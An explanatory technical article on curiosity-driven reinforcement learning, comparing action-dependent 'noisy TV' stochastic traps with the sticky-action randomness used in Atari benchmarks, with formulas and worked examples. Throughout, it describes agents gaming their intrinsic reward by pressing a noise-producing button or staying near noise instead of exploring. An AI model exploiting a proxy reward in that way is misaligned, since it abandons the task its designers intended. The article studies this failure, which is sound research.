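# Action-dependent stochastic traps and how they differ from sticky-action randomness

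## Curiosity rewards and the two kinds of unpredictability

An action-dependent stochastic trap is a failure of curiosity-driven reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Curiosity-driven methods add a second reward, which the program computes for itself and which is large when it fails to predict what happens. This second reward encourages the program to visit places it has not yet seen, which helps in large environments where the task itself rarely gives a reward. The method fails when one of the program's own actions produces unpredictable observations, such as pressing a remote control button that switches a television to a random channel. The program can then collect the second reward indefinitely by pressing the button, so it stops exploring.

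Researchers who want randomness in Atari video games, a common test bed for these methods, usually use "sticky actions" instead, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action rather than carrying out the new one. Coping with sticky actions does not show that an agent would leave the remote control alone.

### Rewards from the task and rewards from the agent

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step t, the environment is in some *state* sₜ and the agent picks an *action* aₜ. The environment then produces a reward and a next state sₜ₊₁, both of which may depend partly on chance. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Often the agent sees only an observation of the state, such as the picture on a game screen, but this distinction doesn't affect the argument below.

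Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

E[ rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … ]

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

This scheme needs rewards to learn from, and many tasks supply hardly any. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the situation to looking for cheese in a huge supermarket with no hint at any step whether the direction is right. That is a *sparse reward*: until the agent stumbles on the goal, every policy looks equally bad. The usual remedy is to add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent generates itself, to the *extrinsic reward* that the environment pays for the task. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding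 Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, write the total in the form that most of this literature shares:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much the agent's curiosity reward counts relative to the task reward. The learning algorithm receives only the total, so it can't distinguish game score from curiosity reward, and the agent will pursue whichever is easier to get.

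Some experiments drop the extrinsic reward and train agents on curiosity alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version of their agent scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although points had no influence on its training. They caution that game score is only a proxy for exploration, since a curious agent may explore parts of a game that award no points. The result still explains why people use the method despite its defects, since prediction error is often a useful signal for an agent with no other guidance.

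To compute that signal the agent needs a second learned component, a *forward model*, which takes the current state and action and forecasts what comes next. *Prediction-error curiosity* pays the agent the error of this forecast. Burda and colleagues start from a version in which the model outputs a probability p for each possible next observation:

intrinsic reward = −log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This quantity is the *surprisal* or log loss. It is zero if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. In practice they use a simpler version. The model f outputs a single forecast, and the reward is its squared distance from what happened:

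intrinsic reward = ‖ f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁ ‖²

The second formula is a special case of the first. If the model's forecast is a Gaussian of fixed width, the negative logarithm of its density is the squared distance, up to a scale factor and an added constant. With either formula, the agent may predict an encoding of the screen instead of the raw pixels. The encoding is usually a shorter list of numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen.

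The reward is intended to make the agent explore. In a familiar room, the model has had plenty of practice, so its errors are small and the reward is low. Behind an unopened door, the errors are large, so the agent goes through it. The agent then moves on only if the reward in the new room falls as the model learns it.

### A coin that never becomes familiar

Suppose one of the agent's actions tosses a fair coin, and the next observation is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The forward model assigns probability q to heads. Its squared error is (1 − q)² after heads and q² after tails, which averages to 0.25 + (q − 0.5)². Its log loss in bits is −log₂ q after heads and −log₂(1 − q) after tails.

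| Forecast of heads | Average squared error | Average log loss | Part that learning can still remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.74 bits | 0.16, or 0.74 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 1.13 bits | 0.04, or 0.13 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit | none |

If a model initially overestimates the probability of heads, its errors will fall with training until q = 0.5. From then on, the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1, and the log loss is 1 bit. More tosses won't lower either figure, because there is nothing left to learn about the coin.

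Suppose the agent can also press a switch that always lights a lamp. If its model has not been trained on the switch and forecasts 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.25 for the first press, the same as for a coin toss. After some practice, it receives no reward for lighting the lamp but still receives 0.25 for each toss. We therefore can't tell from the size of a single error whether there is anything left to learn.

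Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more experience would remove it, as with the model's inaccurate estimate for the coin or its lack of data on the lamp. *Aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die) remains after any amount of experience because the outcome itself is random. In the table, the last column is the epistemic part of the error and the bottom row is the aleatoric part. An exploring agent should seek out epistemic uncertainty and be indifferent to aleatoric uncertainty, but prediction-error curiosity rewards the sum of the two.

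Papers use different terms for the two kinds of unpredictability. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) uses "novelty" and "noise". *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) calls the learnable part "uncertainty" and the unlearnable part "risk", so its "uncertainty" covers only what others call epistemic uncertainty.

The two kinds of unpredictability are harder to separate in practice than in the coin example, because the distinction depends on what the model can learn. Savinov and Lillicrap describe a curious agent in a 3D maze that spent its time marking the walls with a laser-like gadget instead of looking for the goal. They write that the marks were predictable in theory, but that predicting them required more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. Although nothing about the marks was random, the forward model's error stayed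 high, and the agent behaved as it would have in front of a coin.

### Conditional entropy as the floor

The coin is one case of a general result. Let τ be the true probability distribution of the next state, given the current state and action, and let p be the model's forecast of it. For any outcome, −log p equals −log τ plus log(τ/p). Averaging over outcomes as they really occur gives

expected log loss = H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + KL(τ ‖ p)

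H is the *conditional entropy*: the average surprisal of the next state for an observer who knows the true probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's forecast is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when forecast and truth agree. Training can shrink the second term and has no effect on the first. As Jarrett and colleagues put it, the curiosity reward in a stochastic environment does not converge to zero even with infinite experience; it converges to the entropy. (The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true distribution. If it is not, the reward settles higher still, as with the marks on the wall.)

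The entropy is 0 bits for the lamp and 1 bit for the coin. For a remote control that picks one of eight channels with equal probability, it is 3 bits per press if each channel shows a fixed picture. Seeing all eight pictures many times does not lower the entropy because, as Savinov and Lillicrap stress, the pictures become familiar but which of them comes next stays unpredictable.

With squared error, the floor is the variance of the next observation, summed over its components, and variance can rank events differently from entropy. For example, one fair coin flip might make a single pixel black or white, while another makes a thousand pixels all black or all white. Each event has 1 bit of entropy, but if black is 0 and white is 1, the summed squared error settles at 0.25 for the first and 250 for the second. Since most practical agents use squared error, the reward they get from a source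 of noise depends on both how random it is and how much of the observation it fills. With log loss and continuous observations, entropy can be negative, so zero is no longer a natural floor, but noisier outcomes still have higher entropy.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured the effect in a neural network trained to predict the second image in a pair of handwritten digits from the first. A 0 was always followed by the identical image, and a 1 by a random digit between 2 and 9. The network learned to predict what followed a 0, but its errors after a 1 stayed high because the best prediction under squared error is a blurred average of the possible images, which matches no actual digit well. The random transitions therefore kept producing much larger intrinsic rewards. The task involved no actions, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond, but it does confirm that the error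 floor appears in a trained network as well as in theory.

The entropy H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is conditioned on both the state and the action, so the floor can be higher in some states than in others, or higher for one action than for its alternatives. A source of noise can become a trap when the agent can choose between these states or actions. A better reward would have to include the KL term and leave out the entropy, which is hard because the agent observes only their sum.

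### Where the terms come from

Jürgen Schmidhuber described the error reward in a 1990 technical report and in the conference paper *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The controller, which would now be called the agent's policy, received reinforcement whenever the world model's predictions were wrong. As the model improved, the reinforcement faded and the controller turned to parts of the environment that it could not yet predict. Schmidhuber called this "boredom". He later wrote in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005) that the scheme had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high, which is not true of the coin.

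Schmidhuber described the flaw in a second paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). He wrote that in a non-deterministic environment, the controller will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep receiving reinforcement, even though nobody can expect the model to improve. He proposed rewarding changes in the model's reliability instead of its errors, an idea now known as learning progress.

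His later review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (2019), describes an agent stuck in front of a screen of white noise, but that earlier paper doesn't mention a television. Savinov and Lillicrap credit the phrase "noisy TV problem" to Burda and colleagues, but the television that Burda and colleagues describe stands in a maze, and the agent holds the remote control. They were interested in an agent that is itself the source of the randomness, and can therefore reward itself without making any progress.

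The term "noisy TV" covers two devices. One shows white noise continuously, so the agent only has to stay where it can see the screen; this is *state-dependent noise*. The other produces noise only when the agent presses a remote control, which makes it *action-dependent noise*. When a paper reports that its method withstands the noisy TV, the reader has to check which device the experiment used.

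The term "stochastic trap" has a similar history. Shyam and colleagues used it for a test of whether their agent could distinguish risk from uncertainty. The agent moved left or right along a chain of states, and they altered the leftmost state so that the next state was a 50/50 draw whichever action the agent took. As with the coin, the entropy was 1 bit for either action. This original trap was state-dependent, because the agent could seek out or avoid the noisy state but could not affect the noise once there. By 2022, Mavor-Parker and colleagues were writing about "action-dependent stochastic traps", in which agents could trigger the noise with a particular action.

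## How sticky actions add randomness to Atari games

Atari games contain almost no randomness, so researchers who want an agent to face chance events have to add them. They usually run the games through the *Arcade Learning Environment* (ALE), a platform that connects learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. A game in the ALE always starts in the same state, and in almost every game the same sequence of joystick actions leads to the same result. The original console had no source of entropy for generating pseudo-random numbers (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2017).

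An agent can exploit a deterministic game by memorizing a list of actions. Such a list is an *open-loop* policy, because nothing on the screen affects what the agent does next. A *closed-loop* policy chooses each action based on what the agent observes. Both can earn the same score in a deterministic game, so you can't tell from the score which one the agent has learned.

### High scores from memorised sequences

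Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute to show how far memorisation can go. It builds a tree of every sequence of actions and observations it has tried. Because the game is deterministic, one visit to a branch is enough to learn its exact value. The Brute then replays the best sequence it has found, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better sequence.

After 50 million frames of play, the Brute outscored two ordinary learning methods in two of five games. One was DQN (deep Q-network), the neural-network method that first reached human-level scores in a large share of Atari games. The other was Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, a linear method that works from hand-designed descriptions of the screen. In Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN and 4,173 for Sarsa. In Space Invaders, it scored about twice as much as either. It scored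 lower than both in the other three games, including Freeway, where it scored 1.1 points and they scored about 32.

That result is mixed, but in an earlier test by some of the same researchers, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. The earlier test used a different evaluation protocol.

Machado and colleagues also reproduce an experiment on two versions of an agent with an evolved neural network. One version memorised action sequences, while the other trained with random disturbances. Across 61 games, the memorising version did better without noise and much worse under several mild forms of it. An agent's rank could therefore depend on whether the experimenter added noise, and different groups were adding it in different ways.

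### The rule at each frame

Machado and colleagues wanted one standard form of noise. It was to depend on as little history as possible, and it was to leave the games no harder for agents that didn't rely on determinism. It also had to work without changes to the emulator. Their answer was a rule that sits between the agent and the game. At each frame t, the agent requests an action a, and the game executes

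Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

The *stickiness* ς is the chance that the game ignores the request and repeats the action it executed last. The recommended value is 0.25.

The game repeats the last *executed* action, which may differ from the last one the agent requested. Suppose the player has been moving left, and the agent requests "right" for the next frame and "fire" for the one after. If the game repeats at the first frame, the player moves left again and the request for "right" never takes effect. If the game also repeats at the second frame, the player moves left again, because left is still the last action executed.

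When the agent requests the action already in progress, the game executes that action whether or not the sticky rule applies. Sticky actions therefore add randomness only when the agent tries to change its action, so the agent has some control over the amount of randomness.

### How long a new action waits

The rule fixes how long a change of action takes to get through. Say the game has been executing "left" and the agent requests "right" at every frame from now on. At each frame, the game repeats "left" with probability ς and switches with probability 1 − ς. For the switch to come after a delay of exactly k frames, the game must repeat k times in a row and then switch:

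P(delay = k) = ς^k · (1 − ς)

This is a geometric distribution. To find its mean, add up the chances that the delay lasts at least one frame, at least two frames and so on:

mean delay = ς + ς² + ς³ + … = ς / (1 − ς)

At ς = 0.25 the mean is 0.25/0.75, or one third of a frame. (The 2017 text of the paper prints the exponent on the other factor, as (1 − ς)^k · ς. That can't be right: it would let only a quarter of new actions through at once and give a mean delay of three frames.)

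Most agents use *frame skipping*, where the agent chooses an action once and the system requests it for a fixed number of frames, usually four or five. With sticky actions, the game still randomly either executes the requested action or repeats the last executed one at each of these frames. Once the requested action has been executed, the two are the same, so the game executes the agent's choice for all the remaining frames.

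| Delay before the new action | Probability at ς = 0.25 | Frames of the new action in a window of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 4 |
| 1 frame | 18.75% | 3 |
| 2 frames | 4.69% | 2 |
| 3 frames | 1.17% | 1 |
| 4 frames or more | 0.39% | 0 |

So only about one in 256 of the agent's changes of action is lost entirely. Usually, the new action starts at most one frame late.

Machado and colleagues cap an episode at five minutes, or 18,000 frames. That is 60 frames a second, so the mean delay is about 6 milliseconds. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the ALE, says in its *Environment Specifications* that 0.25 was chosen because it was the highest stickiness at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls.

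A memorised plan with 20 changes of action runs without any delay only 0.75²⁰ of the time, or about 0.3%. Even a short delay may leave the game in a state the plan wasn't made for, and an open-loop agent cannot adjust.

### What happened to the scores

Machado and colleagues reran the same three algorithms with ς = 0.25. Each cell below gives the average score without sticky actions, then with them.

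| Game | The Brute | DQN | Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 4,173 → 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 2,098 → 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 1,340 → 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 | 723 → 583 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by at least 62% in every game, and by 96% in Asterix, where it had been furthest ahead. DQN's score fell by 11% in Asterix and changed by 3% or less in the other games. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute.

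This is fair as a comparison between the algorithms, but sticky actions did not fully meet the aim of leaving difficulty unchanged. Sarsa scored lower in all five games, and the largest drop, 19% in Space Invaders, is unlikely to be chance with 24 runs per setting. When Machado and colleagues extended the benchmark to 60 games and compared their results with published ones, they noticed lower scores for the two learning methods in Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

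### The alternatives they rejected

Researchers had already tried several other ways of adding noise. The simplest was to begin each episode with a random number of *no-ops*, actions that do nothing, so that the agent takes over at a slightly different moment each time. This doesn't interfere with the agent's control, but the game is still deterministic from that moment on. With at most 30 no-ops, there are only 31 possible openings, so an agent could memorise a sequence of actions for each. In Freeway, starting no-ops have no effect.

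*Human starts* place the agent in a position taken from a recording of a person playing. The positions are more varied, but the game is again deterministic afterwards. The researcher also has to choose the positions, and the choice affects the score. For example, an agent that enters a game of Pong late can't reach the 21 points available from the beginning.

Random actions avoid this weakness because the noise continues throughout the episode. With a small probability, the game replaces the agent's choice with a legal action drawn uniformly at random. Machado and colleagues object that this can ruin a good policy in places where one wrong move is fatal. Their example is Q\*bert, whose hero hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. A random action may send him off even if the agent never chose that direction, whereas sticky actions only repeat an action the agent chose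 earlier.

The closest alternative was the *random frame skip*, in which each action lasts for a random number of frames. OpenAI's Gym, then a popular toolkit for reinforcement learning, used this method. It varies how long an action lasts but not when it starts, so the agent's reaction time remains perfect. The method also requires frame skipping, and the agent can't respond to anything that happens during an action until the action ends. Since the time between decisions varies, so does the discount on future rewards.

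Machado and colleagues use Q\*bert again to distinguish sticky actions from a plain random delay. If a delay keeps the hero's last direction in force for a set time, the agent can only wait. Under sticky actions, the agent can request a no-op before the hero lands on the edge, and with high probability the no-op takes effect in time.

They also considered running the game in real time, so that ordinary communication delays would supply the noise. They rejected this because results would vary between computers, and a fast enough connection would make the game deterministic again.

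They base these judgements mostly on how each method works, and report no scores for the Brute under the alternatives. The case against no-ops and human starts is still strong, because the game stays deterministic under both. The case against random actions depends on how often they occur, since a small enough probability would do little harm in most games.

### A test of control

The protocol was meant to test whether an agent can still play well when its control over the game is slightly imperfect. The Farama Foundation says the aim is to separate research on trajectory optimisation, which looks for one good sequence of actions, from research on robust controllers.

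Machado and colleagues treat exploration separately, as one of the open problems in Atari research. They point to Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need thousands of actions to reach its first reward. DQN's average score there was zero after 200 million frames with sticky actions. They suggest that such games may call for intrinsic motivation, but none of their three design requirements concerns an agent that rewards itself for unpredictable observations. Researchers later trained curious agents under sticky actions, although the protocol was not designed for that purpose.

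### Whether sticky actions are still the default

The Farama Foundation has enabled sticky actions by default in the ALE since version 0.5.0, with a repeat probability of 0.25, and strongly encourages researchers to keep that setting. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) also lists 0.25 as the default in the ALE's code.

However, many researchers use the games through an additional layer of software, and the stickiness then depends on that layer. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the ALE now registers two versions of each game. "v5" has a stickiness of 0.25, following the recommendations of Machado and colleagues. "NoFrameskip-v4", which the page describes as the most popular version, has a stickiness of 0. The page also warns that a stickiness of 0.25 can lower an agent's scores, so comparing scores between the two versions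 could be misleading.

Tools for faster or more convenient training often leave sticky actions off by default. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* gives a default repeat probability of 0 for the ALE's own interface for running many games in parallel, and EnvPool, another parallel tool, has the same default. The training library Stable-Baselines3 also disables sticky actions by default, according to its *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*. Starting no-ops are still used alongside sticky actions, and Castro finds a maximum of 30 in all three popular libraries he compares.

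Recent papers also differ in whether and how they use sticky actions. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) follows the 2017 recommendations closely, with a stickiness of 0.25 in 57 games and all 18 joystick actions available. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) does the same, but notes that most work with sticky actions still gives the agent a shorter, game-specific list of useful actions, which should make the task easier. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take in both images and text, combines a stickiness of 0.25 with random starting no-ops in Pong. *AtariBench* (2026) tests the same kind of model but turns sticky actions off to remove randomness.

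In *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025), agents trained in a fully deterministic game and then faced a final test with a stickiness of 0.25, as a check against memorisation. This is close to the original purpose of the protocol, although the agents never learned under noise. *STORI* (2025) goes beyond the standard setting by modifying several Atari games so that experimenters can control different kinds of randomness. It separates noise that depends on the agent's action from noise that doesn't.

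The effect of a stickiness of 0.25 can also vary with the frame skip. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports that value with an effective frame skip of 16, the result of applying a skip of four twice. The mean delay after a change of action is still a third of a frame, but that is about 2% of a 16-frame window, compared with about 8% of a four-frame window.

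## How an agent's own choices create a trap

Noise traps a curious agent when the agent can get more of it by changing its actions. Jarrett and colleagues divide noise into three kinds according to what it depends on, and built a small maze with an example of each.

*Independent* noise occurs whatever the agent does. In one version of the maze, every frame has a 25% chance of carrying a layer of random pixels, and the agent's actions can't raise or lower that chance.

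*State-dependent* noise occurs only in some situations. In another version, four blocks drift back and forth at random. The agent sees only a five-by-five patch of squares around itself, so the blocks add to its prediction errors only when one is nearby.

*Action-dependent* noise occurs when the agent takes a particular action. Here the layer of random pixels appears whenever the agent chooses the no-op.

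Some sources of noise combine the last two kinds. If a television stays on once the agent has switched it on with a remote control, the noise is state-dependent from then on. Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that keeps watching another robot because it can't work out what the other one is trying to do. The first robot chooses to keep watching, although it doesn't cause the other's movements.

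### Moving the random draw outside

It is tempting to define action-dependent noise by its origin, as randomness that the agent produces. Jarrett and colleagues point out that this doesn't work, because we can always describe the randomness as coming from outside. They write the next state as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ₊₁)

where f is a deterministic function and z is a hidden random draw. In the natural description of a coin-tossing button, the draw happens only when the agent presses, so z depends on the action. But suppose instead that the environment draws a number z between 0 and 1 at every step, whether or not the agent presses. If the agent presses, f shows heads when z is below 0.5 and tails otherwise. If the agent does anything else, f ignores z and shows a blank screen. An observer who sees only states and actions can't tell this environment from the original one.

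The same trick works for any environment, a result known as the *reparameterization lemma*. For a given state and action, the possible outcomes divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, each with a length equal to its outcome's probability. Drawing z then selects the outcome whose segment it falls in. The segment lengths depend on the state and action, but z does not.

Whether noise is dangerous depends on how much irreducible error (entropy or variance) each choice brings, written c(s, a), and not on where the random draw comes from. Suppose action A leads to a 1 with probability 0.9 and to a 0 otherwise, while action B leads to either with equal probability. Both can use the same draw z, but the irreducible squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B. An agent that is rewarded for prediction error will therefore prefer B.

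If pressing "left" fills the screen with random red dots and pressing "right" fills it with equally random blue ones, the noise depends on the action. But c is the same for both actions, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Similarly, the random draw behind a sticky action comes from outside the agent, but this alone doesn't determine whether the agent can use it to raise its own errors.

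### Noise that every policy receives

*Policy-independent noise* adds the same expected error c in every state and after every action. A simple case is noise laid over the observation, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write as

o′ = g + ε

where o′ is the next observation, g is the part that follows from the state and action, and ε is unlearnable noise. If ε averages zero and the model's forecast is ô, the expected squared error is

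E‖o′ − ô‖² = ‖g − ô‖² + E‖ε‖²

The cross term vanishes because the model makes its forecast before the noise arrives. The first term on the right is the learnable error, ℓ, and the second is c.

Now take any policy π and add up its discounted rewards over an endless run:

E[ Σ γᵗ(ℓₜ + c) ] = E[ Σ γᵗℓₜ ] + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = E[ Σ γᵗℓₜ ] + c/(1 − γ)

The term c/(1 − γ) doesn't depend on π, so every policy's return rises by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, every policy's return rises by 100.

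*Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves the same result one step at a time. Adding a constant to the reward raises the value of every state equally and leaves each action's *advantage* unchanged. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and many learning algorithms use it to decide which actions to make more likely.

Even if the noise grows or fades over time, it adds the same total to every return as long as no policy can affect its schedule.

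When the noise depends on the state or action, the return becomes

E[ Σ γᵗℓₜ ] + E[ Σ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The second sum now differs between policies and is larger for those that meet more noise. It also becomes more important as training goes on, because once the forward model has learned everything it can, ℓ is close to zero everywhere and only the noise term is left. All policies then tie if c is the same for every choice, but if c varies, the best policy is the one that collects the most noise.

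### Where the proof breaks down

The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends after T steps, the noise adds only c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is 39.5 for 50 steps and 99.3 for 500 steps when c = 1 and γ = 0.99. The agent therefore has a reason to prolong an episode even when doing so doesn't help it explore.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how adding a constant to every reward can change the task. An agent in a grid world receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so every route is equally good. If the constant is larger than 1, the best policy is to never reach the goal.

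Burda and colleagues encountered the same problem in Atari games. They note that a reward of +1 for each step survived is enough to produce high scores in some games, such as Breakout. To avoid this bias, they hid the end of the episode from their agents, so that dying was just another transition, back to a familiar opening screen. For the agent, the run then never ends, so the proof applies again.

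The result can also fail when rewards are normalised. Burda and colleagues divide the curiosity reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted sum. If an agent is driven by curiosity alone, dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change how its policies rank. But it can change the ranking if the agent also earns game points. Noise makes the curiosity rewards more variable, which raises the divisor and shrinks the reward for entering a new room. If the divisor doubles while the game points keep their old scale, the effect is the same as halving β, the weight on curiosity. A policy that gives up points to explore may then rank below one that stays where the points are.

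The form of the error also matters, because learnable error and noise add together when measured as squared errors but not as plain distances. Suppose one transition has a learnable squared error of 1 and another has none. Without noise, their distances are 1 and 0. With noise of squared size 100 on both, the distances are about √101 and √100, which differ by only 0.05. The noise has almost eliminated the extra reward for the learnable transition.

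Even with squared error and endless runs, large noise can hide the useful signal from an agent that has to estimate values from experience. Naik and colleagues give the example of a loop of three states in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the other two give none. At γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The average reward of 1 per step contributes 100 to each value, and the values differ by at most about 2. A neural network whose estimates are off by 2% could easily put the states in the wrong order. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also explains that the network has to learn the shared offset separately for each state, and that its errors can mask the differences between states.

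Naik and colleagues also tested the effect in a queueing task, where an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers. They added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward, which doesn't change which policy is best, but an ordinary learning algorithm behaved substantially differently with each constant. Jarrett and colleagues found that independent pixel noise also held back a prediction-error agent in their maze, and they attributed this to the size of the noise relative to everything else on the screen. So policy-independent noise can slow exploration badly, although it gives the agent no reason to stop.

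*Reward Centering* proposes subtracting a running average from the rewards. This removes a constant offset, and in the queueing task it made learning almost insensitive to the constants added to the rewards. It doesn't remove a trap, because a noise action that gave more reward than the alternatives before the subtraction still gives more afterwards.

### A button and a new room

An example shows how much the two cases can differ. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose one action, the button, produces noise that gives the agent a reward of 1 per step anywhere in the environment. The agent has already learned everything nearby, so its other actions give no reward. A new room d steps away contains 50 transitions, each of which gives a reward of 2 on the first visit and none after that.

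If the agent stays and presses the button forever, it collects

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

If it leaves, it earns nothing for d steps, then 2 per step for 50 steps, and then it goes back to pressing the button. Measured from the door of the new room, the 50 transitions are worth 2 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/0.01 = 79.0. The button presses that follow are worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 = 60.5. The total is 139.5, and the walk discounts it to

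139.5 × 0.99ᵈ

This is more than 100 only if d is 33 or less.

If the same noise instead occurs at every step whatever the agent does, staying is still worth 100. Leaving is worth 100 plus the discounted value of the room's contents, or 100 + 79 × 0.99ᵈ, so leaving is better however far away the room is.

| Steps to the room | Staying | Leaving, if the noise needs a button | Leaving, if the noise always arrives |
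|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 126.2 | 171.4 |
| 33 | 100 | 100.1 | 156.7 |
| 34 | 100 | 99.1 | 156.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 128.9 |

The room and the noise are the same in both cases. An agent that must press a button to produce the noise gives up a reward of 1 for every step it spends walking, while an agent that gets the noise whatever it does gives up none of that reward by walking.

The agent also gains nothing by pressing the button for a while before leaving. If it presses n times first, its return is (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × 100 plus 0.99ⁿ times the value of leaving. This is a weighted average of the values of staying and leaving, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. As long as the rewards don't change, the agent should either leave immediately or never leave.

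A more patient agent does better because distant rewards count for more, but only slightly. At γ = 0.999, the limit rises from 33 steps to 47. As γ approaches 1, the comparison becomes a count of rewards. The agent loses 1 for each step of the walk and gains 1 more from the room than from the button on each of the room's 50 transitions. It therefore never walks 50 steps or more, however patient it is.

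The example gives the agent an advantage by assuming that it already knows how much reward it will get in the room. A real agent has to go there to find out.

### How training tightens the trap

In the example, the rewards are fixed. In training, they change with what the agent learns, and the changes favour the button.

As the forward model learns the nearby rooms, the reward for visiting them falls, but the reward for noise stays the same. The learning algorithm makes actions with higher rewards more likely, so the policy shifts towards pressing the button. An agent that presses it 90% of the time moves on at most 10% of steps, so it sees fewer new states. It then has fewer chances to find a large, learnable prediction error whose reward would compete with the reward for noise.

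New places may also become less rewarding before the agent has seen them. If rooms resemble one another, a model that has learned a few will make smaller errors in the next. Suppose each transition in the new room gives a reward of 1.5 on the first visit instead of 2. The agent will then walk at most 17 steps to reach the room, down from 33. At 1.25, the limit is 9 steps. At 1, the room gives no more reward than the button, and the agent won't go even if the room is next door.

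*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) reports a loop of this kind in a 30-by-30 grid. Each square shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Squares in one half of the grid have fixed patterns that the model can learn, while squares in the other half show a new random pattern at each visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and can move up, down, left or right.

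A curious agent, rewarded for prediction error, abandoned the learnable half within the first few thousand of its 35,000 steps. An agent that moved at random spent 42.6% of its last 5,000 steps there. At the end of training, Bhaskara and Wang measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half. The average error, measured as Euclidean distance, was 7.11 for the curious agent and 2.35 for the random one. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, so by then the curious agent's model was no better than a constant guess.

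That figure also helps explain why the agent had no reason to return to the learnable half. The irreducible error in the noisy half is also 7.07, so a visit to the learnable half would have given the agent about as much reward as the noise at first, and less with each repeat.

The noise in this experiment depends on the agent's location, not its action, and the agent starts beside the noise. The experiment is therefore direct evidence for the feedback loop, but not for the effect of a button. The results are averages over five runs in a deliberately simple environment.

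### Carrying the trigger

A button that works everywhere harms exploration more than a noisy place does, because the agent discounts the noisy place's reward by the time it takes to get there. In a variant of the example, the button is replaced with a television 50 steps away that gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step it spends watching. A new room lies 40 steps in the opposite direction.

If the agent goes straight to the television and stays, its return is 100 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5. If it explores the room first and then walks the 90 steps back to the television, it collects 52.8 from the room and 16.4 from the television, or 69.2 in total, so it explores the room first. With the button, staying is worth 100 and going to the same room is worth only 93.3, so the agent never sees the room.

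Once an agent reaches a noisy place such as the television, it can be less likely to explore than an agent with a button. Exploring means giving up the television during both the walk out and the walk back, so the agent will leave only for a room within 23 steps, compared with 33 for the button. But an agent may see much of the environment before it finds the television, whereas the button is available from the first step.

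A button is also easier for an agent to find and learn to exploit than a television. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested agents in a grid world with seven actions, one of which, "done", did nothing except replace about half of the next observation with random values. An agent choosing at random would pick "done" about once every seven steps, wherever the agent was. To exploit it, the agent only has to learn to choose the same action everywhere, whereas it would have to discover where a television is and learn a route back from each part of the environment.

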